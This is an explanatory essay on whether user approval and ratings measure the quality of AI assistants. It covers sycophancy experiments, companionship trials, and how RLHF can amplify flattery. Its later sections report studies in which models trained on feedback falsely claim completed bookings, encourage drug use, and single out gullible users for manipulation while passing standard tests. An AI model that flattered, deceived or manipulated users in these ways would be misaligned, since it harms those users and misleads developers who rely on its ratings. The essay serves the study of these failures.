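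Even users who carefully compare two working programs may not be able to tell which is more secure. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code on most tasks and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts tended to produce fewer vulnerabilities.

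AI assistants don't inevitably make code less secure. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues had 58 students write a small program in C, and those with an AI assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. Today's models also write much better code than Codex did. Misplaced confidence is the more lasting problem, because users see no warning when the code is unsafe.

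Flattery can make such mistakes harder to correct. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites work by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic assistants kept novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. A beginner who has misunderstood a problem needs the assistant to contradict her, but she may be least likely to approve of it when it does.

### Four versions of one assistant

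Naveed and Fain studied how people respond to an assistant that contradicts them. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The objective version was told to put accuracy first, point out bad reasoning, and hold its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. The softly sycophantic version was told to affirm the user first and raise doubts gently. The strongly sycophantic version was told to agree even when its own answer would have been different. The baseline version got no special instructions.

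They first ran all four versions through existing tests. The four were about equally accurate on neutral questions, where no user expressed a view, but they differed when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%. The baseline was also sycophantic on one set of opinion questions, where it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time. The objective version agreed 54.8% of the time, and 50% would be neutral.

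Two studies with real users followed, in which the researchers randomly assigned each person to one version. In one, 200 people discussed three policy questions with their assigned version: whether social media companies should moderate more strictly, whether a four-day working week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. In the other, 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after at least two rounds of feedback. A separate AI model graded the drafts from 0 to 5, without information about which version had helped or whether a draft was the first or the last.

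| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy after pressure | Satisfaction compared with the objective version (5-point scale) | Average improvement in emails (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Softly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 | 0.24 |

People who discussed policy with the objective version were less satisfied and felt less respected than people who used any other version. They also trusted its information and reasoning less, with an average score of 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the baseline. They lost confidence in their opinions in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. Losing confidence in an opinion on a contested question may be a sign of good thinking, but people are unlikely to enjoy it.

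The accuracy figures come from test questions, while the satisfaction ratings come from policy debates with no agreed answer. No participant knowingly chose a false statement over a true one, so the results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The objective version was also instructed to be direct and skip unnecessary praise. People may have disliked its manner rather than its independence, and they are the authority on whether they felt respected.

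Across the three other versions, accuracy under pressure fell from 59.6% for the baseline to 8.7% for the most flattering, yet users' ratings of satisfaction, trust and respect showed no significant difference. A developer choosing between those two on ratings alone would not have known that the most flattering version gave way almost every time a user insisted on a falsehood. The extra flattery didn't raise ratings either, perhaps because the baseline already flattered users as much as they wanted.

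The objective version's independence didn't clearly improve the emails either, so an assistant that users like less doesn't necessarily help them more. Its users added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but final quality didn't differ significantly between the four groups. After adjustment for the first drafts, the objective group finished 0.03 points above the baseline, with a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely. However, complaining about headphones may be too easy to need tough feedback, and an AI grader may miss things that a human reader would notice.

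### When users judge well

Patients' ratings of hospitals sometimes track the quality of care. *Association of patient experience and the quality of hospital care* (Abdalla, Pavlova and Groot, 2023) followed 17 Saudi hospitals through 13 quarters. Hospitals with better patient ratings had fewer readmissions, shorter stays and fewer infections, with correlations between about −0.30 and −0.39. Ratings did not correlate significantly with deaths. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014) reviewed earlier research and also found that better patient experiences went with better clinical outcomes and safer hospitals.

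Patients can't see bacteria on a catheter, but they can see whether a nurse comes when they call and whether anyone explains what happens next. A well-run hospital probably does better both at these things and at preventing infections, so patient ratings are useful for comparing hospitals. They are poor evidence of whether a particular patient needed a scan. The link between ratings and infection prevention could also weaken if a hospital tried to raise its ratings directly, since it could improve its explanations without preventing more infections.

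Results that people can see affect their approval most clearly. Sanghavi and colleagues found a marked gap on only one question, which asked how often patients saw their doctor within 15 minutes of the appointment time. The tenth of professionals whose patients got the most unnecessary care scored 0.448 points lower on it than the tenth whose patients got the least, more than seven times the largest gap on any other question. Patients could easily time their wait, but to judge a scan they would have needed to know what would have happened without it.

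Expertise helps only when it covers the quality being judged. METR's developers knew their own code thoroughly but not how long a task would have taken another way. Expertise doesn't remove prejudice either. The physicians marked answers down because they came from an AI.

Quick consequences matter because they let people learn. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein (2009) argue that experts can trust their intuitions only if their field is regular enough to be predictable and they have had long practice with good feedback. Weather forecasters, for example, learn the next day whether it rained. A baker who signs one supply contract every few years gets almost no practice at judging them. A patient with frequent colds gets plenty of practice at judging treatments, but he can't learn that he was wrong about one because his colds always clear up anyway.

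The same person can judge one piece of code well and another poorly. If a programmer asks for help with a failing calculation, she can run it on figures she has already worked out by hand, so her approval is strong evidence that it works. If she then asks for a login page and gets in with her own password, she has learned only that the page admits the right person. Her approval is little evidence that it keeps everyone else out until she attacks the page herself or finds someone who knows how.

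## Whether satisfaction is success in companionship and personal advice

A programmer can test a login page by attacking it, but there is no similar test for a conversation that someone has for its own sake. Suppose a widower chats with an assistant for half an hour every evening. He enjoys the conversations, sleeps better after them and gives most of them a thumbs-up. If all he wants is pleasant company, the conversations seem to succeed as a joke does, by pleasing him.

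But he could be equally content whether he still played cards with friends on Thursdays or had stopped going because the assistant was less trouble. People who think the second life is worse are judging the assistant by something besides his satisfaction. Others may think that how he spends his evenings is entirely his own business, in which case they are treating the assistant as entertainment.

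Whether satisfaction counts as success matters for ordinary assistants as well as companion apps. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of that third had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

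### The case for treating company as entertainment

The widower is the authority on whether a conversation comforted him, just as the man on the train is the authority on whether a joke amused him. People also seem to be the authority on whether they are lonely, since someone can feel lonely in a crowd or be content alone.

People also keep human company for pleasure alone. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes friends who enjoy each other's wit without caring much about each other's character. He ranks these friendships below those between good people who want the best for each other, but he still calls them friendships. If it's acceptable to have a friend only because they are amusing, it's hard to see why an assistant must offer more than amusement.

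There is also some evidence that AI support works. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran six studies with 3,341 people and found that people feared negative judgement less after getting support from an AI than from a human, which improved their well-being. People also found the AI more empathetic than they had expected, which made its support feel more effective. These studies dealt with minor upsets, and the second benefit may shrink as people come to expect more from AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness.

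### The flatterer and the friend

Aristotle also gives an argument for the other side. He observes that a friend and a flatterer are both pleasant to be with, but people praise the friend for aiming at our good and reproach the flatterer for aiming only at our pleasure. He takes this as a sign that pleasure and the good are different.

Plutarch, writing about four centuries later, devoted an essay to telling friends from flatterers. A friend speaks frankly when frankness is needed, while a flatterer agrees with whatever he hears. Plutarch suggests changing one's mind to see whether the other person follows. He says he has no use for a friend who nods whenever he nods, because his shadow does that better. Naveed and Fain tested assistants under pressure in much the same way, and their most flattering version nearly always gave in.

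Plutarch warns that a clever flatterer imitates frankness by scolding people about small faults and ignoring large ones. An assistant could do this by correcting the punctuation of a cruel email while praising the decision to send it. The user would then mistake the assistant's flattery for honest advice.

But Plutarch thinks people in misfortune need comfort more than frank speech. A friend and a flatterer might therefore say the same kind things to the widower in the week after his wife's death. If he later began sending his savings to a stranger he had met online, only the friend would object. His thumbs-up for a kind conversation can't show whether he has been talking to a friend or a flatterer, because that depends on what the assistant would have said in a situation that hasn't come up.

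The widower could reply that he never asked for a friend. Nobody blames a novel for failing to warn its reader about money. That is a good answer if he keeps treating the assistant like a novel, but people's attitudes can change with use. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users rated a model on a 100-point scale from tool to friend, and relationship-seeking versions of the model moved their ratings about 14 points towards friend. Most people still placed it nearer to tool.

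What people say they want from AI also differs from what they get. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked 228 people what kinds of support they would value when discussing a personal problem. They wanted understanding and encouragement much more from people close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information equally from both. When 391 others discussed a problem with an AI, a sycophantic version made them feel more understood and encouraged than a neutral one did, but gave them no more useful information. So a person may come to an AI for information and receive the understanding and encouragement they would normally look for from a friend.

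### Three trials of repeated use

It may take time to tell whether a companion is good for someone. Three trials have followed users for three or four weeks. Fang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied ordinary use of ChatGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o as advisers on personal problems.

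Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. They added a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activity as it wrote, and set the vector's strength with a multiplier, λ. At λ = 1, the model joked, spoke as if it had feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. At λ = −1, it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Steering gives finer control than written instructions, and users can't easily override it through conversation.

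| Trial | People | Length of use | What the researchers varied | Comparison without regular AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Four weeks, with a short conversation each weekday | Relationship-seeking, topic, and memory of earlier conversations | A separate group of 1,506 who had one conversation |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | Three weeks, with 12 conversations | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging replies | A group without AI, which took only the first and last surveys |
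| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Four weeks, with at least five minutes requested each day | Text or one of two voices, and the kind of topic | None |

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the urge to seek it out or continue. The two usually go together, but a gambler can feel driven to play a slot machine he no longer enjoys. People could similarly come to want a companion more while enjoying it less.

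In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions about 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference was about 4 points, because ratings had fallen a little for the relationship-seeking versions and risen slightly more for the others. A developer who asked for ratings after one conversation would have greatly overestimated how much more engaging people would find the relationship-seeking versions a month later. Averaged over the month, users rated the two kinds about equally helpful.

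Wanting followed a different course. Each week, people reported how sad they felt when conversations ended, and those with relationship-seeking versions scored about 6 points higher. Their sadness also grew faster over the month, even though they felt less understood than at the start. By the end, their interest in having an AI companion in future was about 6 points higher, after adjusting for their earlier interest.

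About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show this pattern. For people who also talked about emotional topics, they estimate one more for every 11.

This doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of users became addicted. People miss old friends whose company is no longer exciting, just as some users missed GPT-4o. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but people with relationship-seeking versions were no more likely to do so on average. The largest group, 45%, came to both like the AI more and want it more.

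Even so, the results give developers a reason to be careful with return visits as an approval signal. Someone who returns may want the conversation more while enjoying it less, or may not want it at all. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes users of Replika, a companion app, who felt guilty about "abandoning" their companions by deleting or neglecting them. Users may also never reach a natural moment to leave a companion.

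Knox and colleagues compare some companion designs to giving a cigarette to a smoker who wants one now but also wants to quit. Satisfying the craving isn't a success by the smoker's own standards. The widower is in the same position if he wishes he didn't need his evening conversations, but not if he is glad to look forward to them, even if he would be sad to lose them.

Users in Kirk and colleagues' trial liked moderate relationship-seeking best, at about λ = 0.5, and the strongest version put them off, so ratings wouldn't necessarily push a developer towards the most effusive companion. But the moderate version also produced the most attachment and the most interest in future AI companionship. The median model released in 2025 behaved roughly like one at λ = 0.28, so by this estimate a further increase in relationship-seeking would have raised both approval and attachment.

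### Effects on health and other relationships

A month of using relationship-seeking AI produced no detectable benefit to people's emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. The estimate for social health was 0.04, too small to distinguish from no effect. People felt somewhat better straight after talking to the friendlier versions, but this advantage shrank over the month.

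If companionship is entertainment, these results don't show that it failed, because users can enjoy it even if it doesn't relieve depression. The results count more against the claim that a friendlier companion makes people less lonely or improves their mental health. The trial recruited from the general population, so it provides less evidence about severely isolated people, who might have more to gain.

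People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group did slightly better and the emotional group about the same. Perhaps talking about feelings did no harm but took up time that people could have used better. The comparison with the one-conversation group is less reliable than the others, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the one-conversation and month-long studies.

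Fang and colleagues found that loneliness fell slightly over four weeks of using ChatGPT, but people also spent slightly less time socialising. The study had no group that used no AI, so the researchers couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the cause of either change. People who talked to ChatGPT by voice ended up a little less lonely than people who typed, though this advantage faded with heavier use. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those free to discuss anything, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

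People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. The researchers adjusted for how people scored at the start but didn't control how long each person talked. Long conversations may have made people lonelier, or people whose month was going badly may have talked more. Either way, a developer can't assume that users benefit more when they spend more time with an assistant.

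Participants in the trial used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend hours with a companion. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. An average over all users could therefore look reassuring even if these few were doing badly.

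An AI companion may also affect how much people enjoy one another. In the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of this difference to a change in how people compared the AI with other people. The neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

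The sycophantic and neutral groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and felt about equally understood by them. Their emotional well-being was also no different, and the sycophantic group didn't become less intellectually humble. The drop in social satisfaction was small and came from an exploratory measure. The group without AI took only the first and last surveys, so the comparison can't show whether sycophantic AI made human company less satisfying or neutral AI made it more so.

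It's also unclear whether lower satisfaction was a mistake. Someone who finally feels listened to may realise that his friends listen badly, or he may start to expect them to be as patient as a machine that never needs anything from him. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic AI thought it would take more effort to get someone close to them to understand the same problem. They also felt less need to discuss it further.

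This effect matters even if satisfaction is the only goal. If the widower enjoys his evening conversation a little more but his card game a little less, the assistant's ratings reflect only the gain, so adding up his thumbs-ups would overstate how satisfied he is with his life.

Users may still choose the sycophantic version. When 500 people briefly tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. Although feeling understood is a good reason to choose a companion, it is a weak reason to choose an adviser.

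### Advice about someone outside the conversation

People often ask for advice and comfort together. Suppose a woman has stopped speaking to her sister over an unpaid loan and asks an assistant whether she was right. The assistant says she was, and she feels better. That advice might be sound if the sister had borrowed the money for a holiday and refused to discuss it. But if the sister had lost her job and asked for more time, it could be unfair, even if it pleased the woman just as much.

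Even if the woman knew all the facts, her satisfaction would not be enough to show that the advice was good. A selfish person could know exactly why her sister couldn't pay and still be delighted with advice to humiliate her. Informed and authentic satisfaction may be a good standard for the woman's own well-being, but the advice also affects her sister, who can't rate it. The sister also lacks the protection of a bakery's supplier, who can have his own lawyer read the contract.

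Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how often AI models take the user's side. They tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on three kinds of material:

- 3,027 general requests for personal advice, with answers from people for comparison
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all of which had received the verdict that they were
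- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The paper's headline result is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but the figure is a difference in percentage points. On the general requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper's chart shows how far each model stands above that rate. The Decoder reports these gaps as 38 to 55 percentage points. The average gap is 48 points, so models endorsed the action about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people. A 48% relative increase would have given a rate of about 58%.

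The 49% must be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was 0% and the models' was 51%, and no percentage increase from zero could produce that. Stanford University (2026) applies the 49% to the general requests and the Reddit posts together, which is consistent with an average of the two gaps. For the harmful actions, models endorsed the user 47% of the time.

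The gap is real but depends on how one counts the replies. The rate leaves out replies that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected the action, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper. For the general requests, that left a median of 885 replies per model out of 3,027. When the researchers kept every reply in the total, two of the 11 models explicitly endorsed users less often than people did. The zero for Reddit posts also comes from choosing posts with an unfavourable verdict. Individual readers may have disagreed with some of those verdicts, although the researchers report similar results with other human judges. Companies have since replaced most of these models.

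### How flattering advice affects a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, try to improve matters or change their behaviour.

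| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, with the sycophantic AI | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

These are percentage differences from the other group's average. In the live conversations, the effect on willingness to repair was about half a point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

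People nevertheless preferred the AI that took their side. In the live conversations, they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Many couldn't tell that it was biased. About 7% of those who used the sycophantic version spontaneously described it as fair or objective, compared with 8% of those who used the non-sycophantic one.

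Neither a warmer tone nor a label changed how strongly the replies affected people's judgement of the dispute, although people thought less of a reply when they believed an AI had written it. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by making the assistant sound less friendly or reminding users that it isn't human.

The main weakness of the experiments is what they compared flattery with. In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues told the second AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from that AI's disapproval rather than the first one's flattery. They also deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, so nobody knows who was at fault, and some participants who became more willing to apologise may have done nothing wrong.

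The imagined disputes are better in one respect, because readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, but the participants had nothing at stake. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. After a single conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more, or show less understanding of their point of view, than users of the neutral one. This experiment measured blame rather than willingness to make amends, so both results can be right, but it suggests that agreement alone may have less effect than the larger figures imply.

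Whichever explanation is correct, the ratings are poor evidence of whether the advice was good. People rated an AI higher when it took their side, whether they were imagining a dispute in which they were wrong or recalling one in which either side could have been right. The woman who quarrelled with her sister would probably also rate an AI higher for taking her side.

### Handing over a decision

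Some users want more than reassurance and ask the assistant to decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that this might leave people worse off. An automated system looked for three dangers, each of which it rated by severity:

- The user might come away with a false picture of reality, for example because the assistant confirmed a belief that people were persecuting him.
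- The user might let the assistant make moral judgements for him, such as whether his partner is "toxic".
- The user might let the assistant take over personal decisions or actions, such as what to write to someone he loves.

Severe cases of the first danger were more common than severe cases of the others, but they appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 of the conversations in the study. The same rate across everyone who uses an assistant would still affect many people. The problems were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

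The researchers measured the potential for harm. They usually couldn't see what users did next or know what those users valued, and someone can ask for a romantic message without sending it. In some cases, harm did seem to have occurred. For example, some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-ups than usual. This is a correlation among people who left feedback, so it doesn't show that users like being harmed. Someone with an urgent personal problem may be more grateful for any answer than someone who wants a recipe.

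The researchers suggest that the ratings may reflect short-term preferences that conflict with users' long-term interests. The ratings may also reflect "a robust human desire to defer", which the researchers don't regard as harmful in itself. People follow a doctor's advice or let a friend choose the restaurant without losing control of their lives. If a shy man knows he writes awkward messages and would rather send someone else's, his thumbs-up for a ready-made one may accurately reflect what he wants.

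Checking for later regret would help distinguish the explanations. The shy man's early approval was probably a good guide to his interests if he is still happy with the arrangement after a year, but not if he comes to feel that he courted someone with words that weren't his. In some of the conversations, the assistant wrote every message over 50 to 100 exchanges and gave instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. The person receiving such messages might judge the arrangement very differently, but the ratings don't include her opinion.

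## What happens when a model is trained to win approval

Training a model on ratings makes highly rated answers more common, even if those answers are messages that users later regret sending. How much more common such answers become depends on the size of the reward and how heavily the developer trains on it.

### How a reward changes the mix of answers

In the usual form of RLHF, developers train the assistant to earn higher scores from the reward model while keeping it close to the model they started with. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this limit. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and an assistant trained without the limit may end up repeating the same few high-scoring answers.

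The developer therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities of the answers have moved from the old ones. When β is small, drifting costs little. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to divide each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

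Suppose a user shows an assistant a weak business plan. The starting model flatters him 30% of the time and assesses the plan candidly the other 70%. The reward model scores the flattering answer 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The flattering answer's weight is then 0.30 × exp(1/0.5) = 0.30 × 7.39 ≈ 2.22, while the candid answer's weight stays at 0.70. The flattering answer's new share is 2.22 / (2.22 + 0.70), or about 76%.

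The share stops at 76% because of the penalty for drift. Flattering him every time would raise the average reward by 0.70 but incur a penalty of 0.60, a net gain of 0.10. At 76%, the reward rises by 0.46 and the penalty is 0.22, a net gain of 0.24. With β at 2, flattery would rise only to 41%, and with β at 0.25 it would reach 96%. The final share also depends on the starting share. If the model had flattered him only 1% of the time before training, the same reward and a β of 0.5 would have raised that to 7%.

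Real training only approximates this result. But direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced to train models directly on comparisons, optimizes the same trade-off, so a developer can't avoid the problem by switching to it.

### When more training makes answers worse

A reward can be a good guide to quality before training and still produce bad answers when a developer trains hard on it. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are careless and wrong and earn 0 points, 50% are correct and earn 2, and 10% are wrong but flattering and earn 3. Correct answers average 2 points and wrong ones 0.6, so it would be reasonable to trust the scores. But training hard on them would push the model toward the wrong but flattering answers, because those earn the most points.

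| | Careless | Correct | Wrong but flattering | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 50% | 10% | 1.3 |
| β = 2 | 18% | 62% | 20% | 1.8 |
| β = 0.5 | 1% | 40% | 59% | 2.6 |
| β = 0.25 | 0% | 8% | 92% | 2.9 |

Light training helps because it mostly replaces careless answers with correct ones. Once few careless answers are left, the reward can rise further only if flattering answers replace correct ones. A developer watching the average reward would see steady improvement in both stages.

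*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats this pattern as a case of Goodhart's law and reports an experiment that produced it. The researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models to predict its preferences, and then optimised against those predictions. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then fell.

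Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much a larger set of comparisons helps. In their analysis, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely matched this rule, which implies that going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 11%.

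More comparisons only help a reward model predict what the judges like. If the judges share a mistake, as bakers who don't know the local courts would, a model that predicts their preferences perfectly will repeat it.

### When training amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user who is wrong. They divide the starting model's possible answers into those that agree with the user's false belief and those that correct it, then average exp(reward/β) over each group. Training raises the share of agreement exactly when the agreeing group has the higher average. When training is gentle (large β), this reduces to comparing the groups' average rewards.

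Strong training can make a model agree with users more often even when agreeing answers score lower on average, if a few of them score very high. Suppose that every correction earns 1 point, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn nothing and one in ten earns 4, for an average of 0.4. If the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time, gentle training (β = 4) lowers that to 28%, but strong training (β = 0.5) raises it to about 95% because it greatly favors the rare 4-point answers. A developer who tried gentle training first would have seen no sign of this increase.

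Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to comparisons in which a rater chooses between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. The bias depends on the average strength of the raters' preference, measured in log-odds, so a majority for agreement isn't enough to produce it. Suppose the agreeing answer wins by 60% to 40% in nine comparisons out of ten but loses by 99% to 1% in the tenth. The one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins, so a reward model that fits these choices will favour correction on average.

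Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer, as happens whenever an ordinary user gives a thumbs-up.

Balancing the data between the two sides of an issue wouldn't remove a model's bias toward agreement, because raters who reward agreement with both sides teach the model to agree with whoever is asking.

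To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For every question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the selected answers more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

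### A penalty for agreeing

The proposed correction subtracts points from answers that agree with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop agreement from becoming more common than it was in the starting model. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other correction with this effect changes the trained model less. In the business-plan example, the penalty would be 1 point, so the two answers would earn the same reward and flattery would stay at 30%.

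The correction prevents training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove any the model already had. Calculating a separate penalty for every request would be impractical, so the researchers suggest using one penalty for all requests in which the user is mistaken. The developer still needs a way to detect when the user is mistaken and the answer agrees with them. An answer can endorse a belief through what it leaves out, and training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. The researchers haven't tried the correction in a full training run.

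A developer who can check answers directly could drop approval from the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes models rewarded only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, evaluators often said they were unsure, because the training had not made the explanations convincing. Training on an imperfect reward, by contrast, had taught models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong.

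### Users whose approval is easy to win

Flattering everyone is a crude way to raise ratings, and a model that knows something about each user can learn a more selective one. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations, used the best-rated and worst-rated ones as good and bad examples, and trained the model on them. They did this in four settings where a harmful answer could earn a good rating:

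- In conversations like therapy, users wanted support for things they knew were bad for them. The model told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small hit of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea.
- When users asked for a booking, the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The model learned to report that it had made the booking.
- Users who were unsure about a risky step gave better ratings later if they took it and enjoyed it. The model encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that prevents rejection.
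- On political questions, users rewarded agreement. The model learned to endorse extreme views, including a defence of political violence.

The original model had behaved well in almost all conversations, except for some about risky steps. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful answers. The model could see notes about each user, including character traits. It learned to behave properly with most people and harmfully with the 2%. In one pair of conversations, a man called Mateo described shouting at his staff and snapping at his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for recognising the harm and offered to help. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family for being weak and told him to assert his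 dominance.

A developer could easily miss this. Even if all of those users switched from a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up, the overall approval rate would rise by only two percentage points. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking instead, telling a user who wanted a film festival pass that reading so many subtitles could be tiring.

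Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users easy to win over, so the experiment can't show how many real people would respond that way. Notes that call a user gullible also make susceptible users easier to identify than they would normally be. But in follow-up tests where half the users were susceptible, the model could learn to identify them from subtle differences in their first messages or from how they replied. Using paid annotators reduces this risk, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

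### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. One of several changes in the update was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. By Sunday, the company saw that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

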